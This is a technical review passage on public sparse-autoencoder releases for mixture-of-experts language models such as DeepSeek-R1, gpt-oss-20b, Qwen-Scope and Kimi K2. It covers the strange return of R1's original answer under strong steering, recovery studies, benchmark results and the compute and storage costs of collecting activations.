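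A further test would vary the opening of R1's reasoning trace. If R1 processes its opening as if it were part of the prompt, steering should start to work later when the opening is longer and sooner when the trace starts directly with a calculation. Waiting 12 tokens before steering in both cases would show whether the wording matters or only the delay.

### When more steering restores the original answer

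Oversteering normally makes a model fixate on the feature's subject until its output becomes incoherent. In Goodfire's example, oversteering a dog feature makes the text more and more about dogs. As steering strength increased for some R1 features, the steered behaviour appeared, then R1 returned to its original behaviour, and then its output became incoherent.

Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognises that it is confused when something perturbs its activations too much, then stops and corrects course. Goodfire argues that reasoning training might encourage this, since reasoning models often backtrack. If so, it could be difficult to suppress a behaviour such as dishonesty by steering, because the model might work around the change. Goodfire says it hasn't yet systematically studied how often either effect occurs or what causes it.

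Normalisation is the first alternative explanation to consider. The model rescales each vector to a standard size before passing it to an attention block or expert layer, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If the original activation has length 10 and v is at right angles to it, a strength of 30 shrinks the original component to about 32% of its former size, since 10/√(10² + 30²) = 0.32.

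Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength grows, the next-token scores approach values that depend only on the steering direction, not on the prompt. They also show, in a simplified model without normalisation, that the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and falls as the strength increases. They found the same pattern in eleven real language models. This could explain why "512" disappears at high strength, but it doesn't explain why "2048" comes back.

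An invented example shows the difficulty. Treat each answer as a single token and let each token's score be a straight line in the strength: 5 for "2048", α for "512" and 2α − 9 for some meaningless token. The probabilities are then

| Strength | "2048" | "512" | Meaningless token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 26.8% | 73.0% |

The score for "512" rises above the original answer's, but nonsense then replaces it. Once another answer has overtaken the original, 2048, the original can't regain the lead, because the gap between two straight lines changes sign at most once. Rescaling the final vector doesn't change this, since it divides both scores by the same positive number. A return to 2048 requires a less regular effect, either in the layers between the steering and the output or in the text that R1 writes along the way.

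The routers are one possible explanation. Suppose an expert in layer 45 turns the division direction into the answer 512. Its raw score is 1.0 without steering and rises by 0.1 per unit of strength. A competitor for the last of the eight places starts at −0.5 and rises by 0.3 per unit. The useful expert still leads by 1.7 to 1.6 at strength 7, but at strength 8 it trails by 1.8 to 1.9 and the router drops it. Steering would then stop working between 7 and 8 even if the model never recognized that it was confused. Nobody has shown that this happens in R1, but Goodfire's published comparison can't rule it out, because the Llama models that Goodfire had released autoencoders for are dense as well as non-reasoning.

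The feature's direction may also have a different effect at high strength. It overlaps with other directions, whose contributions may be too small to matter at strength 6 but dominate at 10. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier reports of irregular responses, in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

The competing explanations predict different results in experiments that someone with the hardware to run R1 could do:

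| Experiment | Result expected if R1 detects the disturbance | Result expected under a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with "Division" at 6 and add a random direction at 6.7 | R1 answers 2048 again, as at strength 9 | R1 still answers 512, if the return depends on the feature's direction |
| Steer DeepSeek-V3 in the same way | no return, if reasoning training is the cause | V3 returns too, if architecture or size is the cause |
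| Hold the selected experts fixed as strength rises | R1 still returns | no return, if expert swaps are the cause |
| Give R1's steered text to an unsteered copy | the copy corrects itself less often | the copy corrects itself as often, if odd text is enough |

The random direction in the first row has a strength of 6.7 so that the total disturbance, √(6² + 6.7²) or about 9, matches that of "Division" at 9. V3 is an imperfect control because DeepSeek used an R1-series model in V3's training, and an autoencoder for R1 may fit V3 badly. All four experiments need many prompts and features. One arithmetic and one philosophical question can't establish how common the return is, or whether it usually begins at the same strength.

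### Recovery in a model without reasoning training

McKenzie and colleagues later studied a related effect in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, none of them a reasoning model. They asked each model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered it towards an unrelated feature. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each response into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, and scored every attempt out of 100. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature until the model's first attempt averaged 30. Murat Cubuktepe, a co-author, also worked on Goodfire's R1 announcement.

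In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was steered with a feature for body positions and began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B recovered like this in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, and each of the smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models never started over in 7,892 responses. The recovery doesn't depend on autoencoder features, since steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%.

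This is good evidence that a model can recover from steering without any reasoning training. It doesn't reproduce Goodfire's finding, because McKenzie and colleagues counted responses that went wrong and then visibly improved at a fixed strength, while Goodfire compared behaviour across strengths. Recovery was also rare in Llama, and R1 must recover far more often than one time in 26 if it returns to its original answer over a whole range of strengths. Both models have a window of recovery at intermediate strength. In Llama, recoveries peaked slightly below the calibrated strength and declined when stronger steering made the text repetitive.

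To test what triggers the recovery, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, without steering, the opening of an off-topic response as though it had just written it. The unsteered model started over in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's attempts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and a model doesn't need access to the state of its own activations to make one.

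R1 might revert for the same reason. At strengths of 5 to 7, the steered text may be coherent enough that R1 has no reason to recheck it. At higher strengths, the text may become odd enough that R1, which was trained extensively on traces that recheck earlier steps, starts again. R1 would still be correcting itself, as Goodfire hypothesizes, but in response to the text it had written. If so, the traces should show restarts at the strengths where the original answer returns. Goodfire doesn't report whether it saw any.

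On-topic text alone doesn't explain all of the recovery in Llama, though. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues scored the continuation's relevance under three conditions, all with steering on. The score was 8.7 with no helpful preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Ordinary on-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may occur because the model's own correction is better context than a generic passage, or because some internal process helps the model resist the steering.

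Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to recovery. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs of prompt and response. Deleting these features during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while deleting random features of similar frequency and strength gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new prompts, deleting the 26 features reduced recovery by 30–45%. But most recoveries still occurred without them, and about half of the features were at least as active on relevant text, which would be unexpected if they detected when the model goes off topic.

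Training on corrections also had a limited effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic examples of noticing a mistake and recovering. The model started over more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise. They tried only one training recipe, and unlike R1's reinforcement learning, it didn't reward correct answers. Still, a model that often writes "Wait" isn't necessarily better at detecting mistakes.

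### Amplifying experts instead of features

In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *Resa*, steered R1 itself by a different method. They scored experts higher if the router selected them unusually often on the marker that opens a reasoning trace, and lower if it also selected them on the closing marker or on "Alternatively". They then multiplied the weight of the two highest-scoring experts, expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29, whenever the router selected them.

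This can be a large intervention. Eight equally weighted experts have a weight of 0.125 each. With a multiplier of 64, one of them gets a weight of 8 while the other seven still add up to 0.875. The results on AIME 2024, for some of the multipliers tried, were

| Multiplier | Top two experts | Two random experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsteered) | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 73.3% | 70.0% |
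| 64 | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 128 | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| 256 | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| 512 | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The gain from 73.3% to 83.3% is only three problems, and the researchers chose the number of experts and the multiplier by their scores on this benchmark. AIME 2025 is a fairer test, and R1's score there rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, again a gain of three problems. On graduate-level science questions, the same setting lowered accuracy in physics from 91.9% to 89.5%, raised it in chemistry from 49.5% to 50.4%, and left it unchanged in biology. The random experts are a useful control, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence that these two experts govern R1's reasoning.

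When the multiplier was too high, R1 repeated meaningless tokens. The researchers don't describe R1 returning to normal behaviour before that point. Accuracy alone would hardly reveal such a return, since the dip to 73.3% at a multiplier of 8 is probably due to chance.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A feature can influence a model and still be a poor tool for controlling it. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, has the subtitle *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, the benchmark steers a model towards a concept while the model follows an unrelated instruction. GPT-4o scores the result from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method that includes the concept but ruins the answer scores badly.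 Instructing the model to include the concept worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark underrated autoencoders because it relied on existing automatic labels and used the same steering strength for every feature. They identified topic features in Gemma 2 by comparing when each feature was active with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They dropped candidates that scored low on a measure of influence over the output, then tuned the strength of each remaining feature separately, between 100 and 575. Features chosen and tuned this way performed nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting.

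Part of the improvement therefore came from better labels, and part may have come from tuning. Both could also affect Goodfire's demonstrations. Strengths of 5 to 7 worked for two features that Goodfire selected, and Goodfire chose the strength after seeing the results. A fair test would choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure success on another, as Jørgensen and Hansen did.

Goodfire didn't compare its steering of R1 with a prompt. For "Answer Quickly", the obvious test is to prompt R1 to think briefly, then compare the trace length and answer quality with those from steering. Even if the prompt worked better, that wouldn't refute the influence claim, which only requires the feature to have the predicted effect. To test more directly whether the autoencoder was needed, researchers could average R1's layer 37 activations over short traces, subtract the average over long ones,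 and steer with the difference. If that vector shortened R1's thinking just as well, feature 15072 could still influence R1, but researchers wouldn't have needed an autoencoder to find a direction with that effect.

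## Releases for other mixture-of-experts models

Most of the tests suggested so far require running all of DeepSeek-R1, which few researchers can afford. More researchers could run these tests on smaller mixture-of-experts models, at least three of which have public autoencoders: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Goodfire has also trained an autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model larger than R1, and has described how it collected the activations.

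### gpt-oss-20b

Of the three smaller models, gpt-oss-20b is the best stand-in for R1, because its autoencoders were trained on the finished reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, it has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, and was trained with a particular focus on reasoning. OpenAI released no base checkpoint for it. The weights come in a four-bit format, according to Interconnects' commentary *gpt-oss*, so they take up at least 10.5 gigabytes (21 billion × half a byte). They fit on a single graphics card, whereas R1 needs many.

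The first autoencoder came out within days of the model. It was trained on layer 15 and is on Goodfire's Hugging Face page, where it is labelled as a hackathon release and was last updated on 8 August 2025. Layer 15 of 24 is about 63% of the way through the model, close to the depth Goodfire had chosen for R1 and both Llama models.

The researcher Andy Arditi published a larger set of autoencoders in September 2025. According to Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B*, each one reconstructs the residual stream at the end of a layer and has about 131,000 features, more than four times as many as R1's math autoencoder.

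They use a variant of top-k called BatchTopK. During training, it pools the scores of all tokens in a batch and keeps the largest, so k is the average number of features kept per token rather than a fixed number for each. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, a comma with scores of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2 and a number with scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 1.5. Top-k keeps 2.0 and 0.3 for the comma and 5.0 and 3.0 for the number. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores overall, which leaves the comma with one feature and the number with three. This should reduce the filler that a fixed k can produce on easy tokens.

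Neuronpedia has pages for layers 3, 7, 11, 15 and 23, and the spacing suggests there is also one for layer 19. Users can check whether a feature found at layer 15 has a counterpart at layer 11 or 23, which isn't possible for R1 because its release covers only one layer.

Arditi's set also partly addresses the problem that every feature looks like a reasoning feature when all the examples come from reasoning traces. According to Neuronpedia's November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, each feature has two lists of maximally activating examples, one from chats and one from other text. If a supposed backtracking feature is just as active in news articles, the second list should reveal it. However, the first list comes from chats, which are not necessarily reasoning traces.

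The automatic labels need care because different language models can label the same feature differently. On Neuronpedia, one model labels feature 109649 at layer 11 "to", another gives it a label about the discovery of a long-lost art masterpiece, and a third labels it as the start-of-text marker. For feature 58601 at the same layer, one model gives the label "the" and another gives the start-of-text marker.

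One possible explanation is that both features respond mainly to the first token of a text, where activations are often unusually strong. A labelling method that ignores special markers would then base its label on weaker activations elsewhere. Two features are too few to judge the other 131,000 by, and a user requested extra labels for both, perhaps because the first label looked wrong, so they may not be typical. But they show why a single automatic label isn't enough to support a claim about a pattern.

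Neuronpedia gives no configuration for these autoencoders, so k and the training text are missing. It also shows no reconstruction figures. The labels for one feature at layer 3 and another at layer 23 are marked as having no scores. The place to look for k and the training text is Arditi's Hugging Face repository, saes-gpt-oss-20b. Neuronpedia's features come from the version called "trainer_0", so a user who steers with a different version would have the same feature-number problem as the early users of Goodfire's wrong file.

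These gaps are easier to fill than the ones for R1. A researcher with one GPU could run the splice test on gpt-oss-20b in an afternoon, record how many of the selected experts change, and repeat the test at each available layer.

### Qwen-Scope

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) published autoencoders for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Two are mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B with 30 billion parameters and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with 35 billion. Both use about 3 billion parameters per token.

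For both, the release covers the residual stream at every layer. Each layer has two autoencoders, one with 32,768 features and a k of 50 and one with 131,072 features and a k of 100. With 48 layers in the first model and 40 in the second, that makes 176 autoencoders. The larger ones are big relative to the model they describe:

$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 2{,}048 = 536{,}870{,}912 \text{ weights}$$

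The 48 large autoencoders for Qwen3-30B-A3B have about 25.8 billion weights between them, nearly as many as the model itself.

This coverage lets researchers investigate Goodfire's conjecture that a model builds up some features over several layers. A researcher could take a feature from layer 20, find the most similar directions at layers 19 and 21, and continue to earlier and later layers. Feature numbers don't correspond across layers, because Deng and colleagues trained each autoencoder separately. The layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B are numbered from 1 to 48 in the paper, but from 0 to 47 in Qwen's model card and the files.

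Width and k change together in the mixture-of-experts sets, so comparing the two sizes can't show whether having more features gives a better description of the model. Any difference could also come from using more features on each token. The dense models have both values of k at the same width, which isolates the effect of k.

The team trained on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from Qwen's own pretraining data, according to Alibaba Cloud. That is less than half of the 1.3 billion tokens estimated for R1's math autoencoder, although the larger Qwen autoencoders have more than four times as many features. It isn't obviously too little, because with 100 active features per token, the average feature in a larger autoencoder was active about 380,000 times during training. But rare features would have had far fewer examples.

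Nobody outside Alibaba can reproduce Qwen-Scope's training, because the pretraining data is private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* cites this as a disadvantage and introduces Qwen3 autoencoders trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. These autoencoders also cover the outputs of attention blocks and feed-forward networks, which Qwen-Scope doesn't.

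Deng and colleagues report little about the quality of their autoencoders. They say almost all have a "negligible" number of dead features, but they don't give a number or say how long a feature had to be inactive to count as dead. They report no reconstruction error, loss recovered or description scores. They do document one choice that Goodfire didn't specify for R1, which was to remove activations with extremely large norms before training. They found these most often in two of the dense models, especially on the first token of a text. Feature activity on such tokens is therefore hard to interpret, because the autoencoders weren't trained to reconstruct these activations.

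Qwen uses its own licence rather than a standard one like Goodfire's, and the model card prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research. A company that wants to steer a product with these features should read the terms first.

### What a base checkpoint means for claims about reasoning

Deng and colleagues trained the autoencoders for both mixture-of-experts models on base checkpoints. In their release, only Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model, has autoencoders from a later checkpoint. So the public mixture-of-experts autoencoders with the best layer coverage were trained on models that were not yet reasoning models.

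The finished Qwen3-30B-A3B writes reasoning traces, and a user can apply the base autoencoder to its activations. Qwen calls this "reasonable" in most situations in its model card, and the demonstration program is set up to do it, but the card includes no measurements to support the advice. The advice may be good, since later training usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, but it is weakest for features that would be new in a reasoning model.

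The toy autoencoder from the first section shows why if we add a fourth number to each activation. Suppose this number is always 0 in the base model, so no feature points in that direction. The base model's activation on some token is (3, 4, 2, 0), and the autoencoder represents it perfectly with feature 1 at strength 5 and feature 2 at strength 2. Now suppose that after reasoning training, the model uses the fourth number to represent doubt, and the activation on the same token becomes (3, 4, 2, 1.5). No feature depends on the fourth number, so feature 1 stays at 5 and feature 2 stays at 2. The doubt appears only as a squared error of 1.5² = 2.25.

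Failing to find a reasoning feature in Qwen-Scope is therefore poor evidence that the finished model lacks one. Finding one is more informative, because if a feature from the base autoencoder is reliably active when the finished model backtracks, its direction probably existed before reasoning training. That would fit with Ward and colleagues' work, which found a direction in a base model that caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

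Even then, the base model had probably already seen a good deal of reasoning text in pretraining, as DeepSeek's had.

The training text is a separate problem from the checkpoint. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders that differed only in their training text. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one with 400 million tokens of general text and the other with 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. As the title indicates, the text made a large difference. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text could miss a feature of reasoning traces even if the base and finished models were identical.

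One could first run both checkpoints on the same reasoning traces and compare the fraction of variance that the base autoencoder leaves unexplained. If it were 20% for the base model and 21% for the finished one, the autoencoder would describe both about equally well. If it rose to 35% for the finished model, the features would miss much of what changed in training. Training a second autoencoder on the finished model with the same text could settle the remaining uncertainty. This is feasible at Qwen's size, since 0.5 billion activations of 2,048 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up about 2 terabytes for one layer.

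### Qwen-Scope's result on a mixture-of-experts model

*Qwen-Scope* names a mixture-of-experts model in only one of its experiments. That experiment concerns endless repetition, where a model gets stuck writing the same text over and over. This happens too rarely during ordinary reinforcement learning for the training to do much to prevent it.

Deng and colleagues used steering to produce the failure on purpose. The model made a group of attempts at each question, writing all but one normally. For the last attempt, they added the direction of a repetition feature to the residual stream at every step to try to make the model repeat itself. They then trained the model by comparing the attempts, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

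In a hypothetical group of 16 normal attempts that are all correct, each has a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If one is replaced with a steered attempt that gets stuck repeating text and earns 0, the mean reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The stuck attempt then has an advantage of about −3.9 and the others about +0.26, so training pushes the model strongly away from the repetitive text.

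Deng and colleagues ran this on Qwen3-30B-A3B and two dense models, and counted how often each got stuck on roughly 10,000 held-out prompts. In all three, the steered attempts reduced repetition faster and much further than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Other abilities of the mixture-of-experts model changed little, with one exception:

| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary training | With steered attempts |
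|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.75 | 51.43 | 52.23 |
| Flores (translation) | 40.91 | 40.87 | 40.84 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.16 | 69.53 | 69.21 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 48.12 | 48.38 | 48.75 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.98 | 72.29 | 71.25 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 76.56 | 77.64 | 82.40 |

Fewer loops would explain the gain of nearly six points on MGSM more simply than better reasoning would, because a response stuck in a loop never reaches an answer. The two dense models also gained more on MGSM with steered attempts than without. Deng and colleagues don't claim a general improvement and describe the effect on other abilities as mixed.

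This is evidence that features from a base checkpoint can still influence a model after further training, since the reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned version. The experiment doesn't show that the method needs an autoencoder, because it has no comparison with repetitive text made in a simpler way, such as copying a paragraph of a normal attempt 50 times. If that worked equally well, the repetition feature would only be a convenient source of bad examples.

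The researchers had first tried the opposite, steering the model towards better attempts for it to learn from. They gave this up because steering alone couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need precise multi-step reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent. They publish no figures for the failed attempt, but it is still a useful warning about reasoning features because they had every reason to want the method to work. A constant push can make a model repeat itself, but it isn't enough to solve an equation, which takes a different step at each point in the text.

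### Results on dense models

The other results for which *Qwen-Scope* names a model come from dense models, so they can't show how well the autoencoders work when routed experts write to the residual stream.

The study of repetition features in Qwen3-8B is the most relevant to reasoning. Deng and colleagues compared each feature's activity on the first and last occurrence of a repeated token, so any difference was unlikely to come from the token itself. Some features became far more active during endless repetition and stayed near zero in normal responses. Amplifying these features caused repetition, and suppressing them reduced it.

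The researchers expected these features to be specific to the failure, but they were also strongly active when the model repeated a user's question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The features tracked repetition in general, including harmless repetition. Similarly, a "backtracking feature" could pass the same steering tests yet be active in every sentence that starts with a correction.

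A study of unwanted switches between languages found that, in five dense models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, a Chinese-language feature became gradually more active over the tokens before a response switched to Chinese. Removing that feature's direction just before the switch reduced switching, while removing an irrelevant language's direction, as a control, had a negligible effect. Penalising such features during fine-tuning cut switches to Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% of responses in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in Qwen3-8B.

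Deng and colleagues also used features from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B to detect toxic text. They chose features that were active much more often in toxic examples than in clean ones, and classified a new text as toxic if any chosen feature was active anywhere in it. On an English test set with equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models. Always answering "toxic" would score 0.67. Features found in English worked less well in languages more distant from English, especially Amharic, so part of what they tracked was probably English vocabulary.

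Alibaba Cloud claims in its announcement that synthetic examples aimed at inactive features make training data about 15 times more efficient. This figure comes from Qwen3-8B, probably from a comparison of safety training in *Qwen-Scope*. With 4,000 real and 4,000 such synthetic examples, the model handled 77.75% of test prompts correctly, against 78.75% with 120,000 real examples, which is 15 times as many. But accuracy didn't rise steadily with the amount of real data. It was 71.75% with 8,000 real examples and 70.25% with 40,000, so the factor of 15 depends heavily on which amount is used for comparison. The fairer comparison is with 4,000 synthetic safety examples that were not aimed at particular features, which gave 72.00%.

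### Kimi K2 Thinking and the cost of collecting activations

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Goodfire trained an autoencoder on one layer of its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, using activations for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's account is the most detailed public description of the work required to build an autoencoder for a model of R1's size.

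Goodfire first prepared the text, including the model's own responses, and then collected activations while the model processed it. This is much faster than collecting them during generation, because a model can process many tokens of a finished text at once but generates one token at a time, with each depending on the ones before.

Kimi is too large for one GPU, so Goodfire split it across eight. Each GPU computes part of a layer's result, and the parts are then merged. Goodfire copied the vector just after the merge, after the layer had added its feed-forward output, so the autoencoder describes the residual stream at the end of the layer. Goodfire doesn't specify the location for the R1 autoencoders, but its choice for Kimi makes the same location a little more likely.

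Disks are slower than GPUs, so saving the vectors could easily have slowed the model down. Goodfire first copied each vector to spare memory on the same GPU. One background process then moved it to the computer's main memory, and another compressed it and wrote it to disk, so the model could continue without waiting for either.

Matching each vector to its word was harder. For speed, SGLang, the software that runs the model, packs tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and splits long texts into chunks. Goodfire attached a record to each batch and used it to restore every token's text and position. A mistake here would be hard to notice because training doesn't use the words, so the autoencoder could still reconstruct the vectors well. But every list of top examples would show the wrong passages, and every label based on them would be wrong.

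Splitting a text into chunks for speed keeps the full context because tokens in later chunks can still attend to earlier chunks, whereas cutting training traces into separate short pieces shortens the context.

Goodfire reports a speed of 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, and about six hours with ten such machines. The figures agree:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

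That is about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire adds that the work would have taken over a year at a naive speed of 100 tokens per second, though it works out at 347 days.

The storage figure is about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. Kimi's vector has the same length as R1's, 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, the total before compression would be

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \approx 43 \text{ terabytes}$$

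so compression saved a bit less than a quarter, which is plausible. One byte per number would have needed only 21.5 terabytes, so Goodfire must have stored the vectors more precisely than that.

Storage requirements also help explain why the releases for large models cover single layers. Collecting all 61 of Kimi's layers at the same rate would take about 2,600 terabytes before compression. All 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B would take only about 98 terabytes, because the vectors are shorter and Qwen-Scope used fewer tokens (0.5 billion).

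Goodfire says much less about the autoencoder itself. It doesn't name the layer or give the width, k, reconstruction error or share of dead features. It reports that it can steer Kimi's reasoning trace by turning features up or down while the model writes, but gives no success rates. It also doesn't report two obvious checks for a second large reasoning model: whether steering fails on the first tokens, as it did in R1, and whether strong steering brings back the original behaviour.

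A different prompt usually leads to a different trace, because the model reads the prompt before it writes the trace. This casts doubt on the contrast Goodfire draws, in which steering changes the trace itself and prompting generally changes only the output.

Goodfire does not appear to have published the weights. The post doesn't link to them, and the newest model on Goodfire's Hugging Face page dates from August 2025, about three months before Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. Outside researchers therefore can't check the features, even if they have the hardware to run Kimi.

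### The releases compared

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares five suites of open autoencoders, of which only Qwen-Scope includes mixture-of-experts models. Qwen-Scope leaves out Alibaba's largest models. There also seems to be no public autoencoder for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which has 117 billion parameters.

The models with public autoencoders also differ from R1 in how sparsely they use their experts. R1 uses about 5.5% of its parameters on each token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 10% and gpt-oss-20b about 17%. The number of experts that change in a splice test on gpt-oss-20b might therefore be a poor guide to the number that would change in R1.

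In the table, the column for DeepSeek-R1 describes the math autoencoder, and the column for gpt-oss-20b describes Arditi's set.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (total / per token) | 671B / 37B | 21B / 3.6B | 30B / 3B | 35B / 3B | 1,000B / 32B |
| Checkpoint | reasoning | reasoning | base | base | reasoning |
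| Layers | 37 only | several, including 3, 7, 11, 15 and 23 | all 48 | all 40 | one, not named |
| Width | 28,672 | about 131,000 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 32,768 or 131,072 | not published |
| k | 128 | not on Neuronpedia | 50 or 100 | 50 or 100 | not published |
| Training text | R1's solutions to math problems | not on Neuronpedia | private pretraining data | private pretraining data | not specified |
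| Training tokens | not published | not on Neuronpedia | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 3 billion |
| Quality figures | none in the announcement or card | none on Neuronpedia | "negligible" dead features, no number | "negligible" dead features, no number | none |
| Public weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | apparently not |

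## How others have used the releases

Outside researchers can run a released autoencoder on the model's activations to produce new measurements, read the published examples to test some of the labels, or only cite the release. In October 2026, four searches of arXiv and four of the wider web found no study that had done either of the first two for DeepSeek-R1.

That result comes from eight searches and doesn't prove that nobody has used the weights. The searches could easily have missed a student project, a company's internal work or code that never led to a paper. Download counts would help, but Hugging Face doesn't track them for Goodfire's R1 repository.

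The other figures on Goodfire's Hugging Face page suggest a small audience. The R1 release has 21 likes, compared with 39 for the Llama 3.3 70B autoencoder and 43 for the Llama 3.1 8B one. Those two have only 55 and 64 recent downloads, although the Llama models are much easier to run than R1. EleutherAI's autoencoder for the smallest distilled R1 model had 13 downloads in a month. A download doesn't establish use, since a script can fetch a file that nobody opens.

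rakaar's blog post in *Paper of the Day* is the only clear case of citing the release without using it. The post summarises Goodfire's announcement and includes no experiments. The summary is mostly accurate but worded more confidently than the original. It says the features enable "fine-grained behavioral control", while Goodfire had shown only two steering demonstrations.

A search for uses of the releases can also return studies of distilled models that are labeled as R1. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) lists "DeepSeek-R1" among its six models, but the autoencoders it uses for that model come from Llama Scope, which covers Llama models, so the model must be DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

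### The memory R1 needs

At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes. A common server has eight H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total, so the weights alone don't fit. The model can run on two of these servers, or on one newer server with eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each (1,128 in total).

R1 uses only 37 billion parameters on each token, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs by much, because the next token may go to different experts and all of them have to be available. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the total to about 336 gigabytes, but the coarser rounding would change the activations and probably some of the selected experts. A feature's strength might then no longer match Goodfire's databases.

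Some experiments need much less memory. To find out which features are active on a finished text, a researcher needs only the layers up to 37, assuming the autoencoders read the residual stream at the end of that layer. Nearly all of R1's parameters are in its 58 expert layers, and 35 of those come no later than layer 37:

$$671 \times \frac{35}{58} \approx 405 \text{ gigabytes}$$

This fits on one server with eight H100s. A researcher could also use a single 24-gigabyte GPU, more slowly, by loading one layer (about 12 gigabytes), passing every token of the text through it, saving the results and then loading the next layer. Reading all 38 layers from disk at 3 gigabytes per second would take a little over two minutes, plus computation time.

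That method doesn't work for steering, because R1 has to generate new text and each token must pass through all 61 layers before R1 can start on the next. If the 37 billion active parameters had to be read from the same disk for every token, one token would take about 12 seconds and an average mathematics trace of 6,100 tokens would take about 21 hours. A determined researcher with modest equipment can therefore test a pattern claim about R1, but testing an influence claim realistically requires a server that can hold the whole model.

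### Software and hosting

Goodfire's post on Kimi K2 Thinking describes an obstacle besides memory. Software for running large models often records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it for speed, which makes it hard to insert code that captures activations only at certain moments. Code that copies the activation vector on every GPU also saves eight partial vectors if it runs before the GPUs merge their results, or eight identical ones if it runs after.

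The R1 autoencoders also need Goodfire's own loading code, which a user has to copy from a separate repository. Loading EleutherAI's autoencoder takes one line of Python once its library is installed. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, a page in the documentation of the SAELens software library, lists a loading option for each of Qwen-Scope's 96 autoencoders for that model. It also gives the exact location of the activations, such as "blocks.20.hook_resid_post" for the residual stream at the end of layer 20. The R1 model card doesn't give the exact location, so a user who guesses wrong could get plausible-looking features from the wrong vector.

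A shared browser would let people avoid most of this work. As of October 2026, the list of releases on Neuronpedia includes Qwen-Scope, Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, OpenMOSS's set for the distilled R1 model and Arditi's set for gpt-oss-20b, but not Goodfire's release for R1. R1's size explains only part of this omission, because letting visitors test a new sentence would require running R1, but showing pages of top examples that Goodfire has already collected wouldn't. Goodfire's interactive map does let people browse the general autoencoder's features.

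Goodfire had earlier offered Llama 3.3 70B through an API and a playground, according to its post on that model's features, so users could steer the model without their own GPUs. It did not offer similar access to R1 in its R1 announcement, and it has since deprecated the API.

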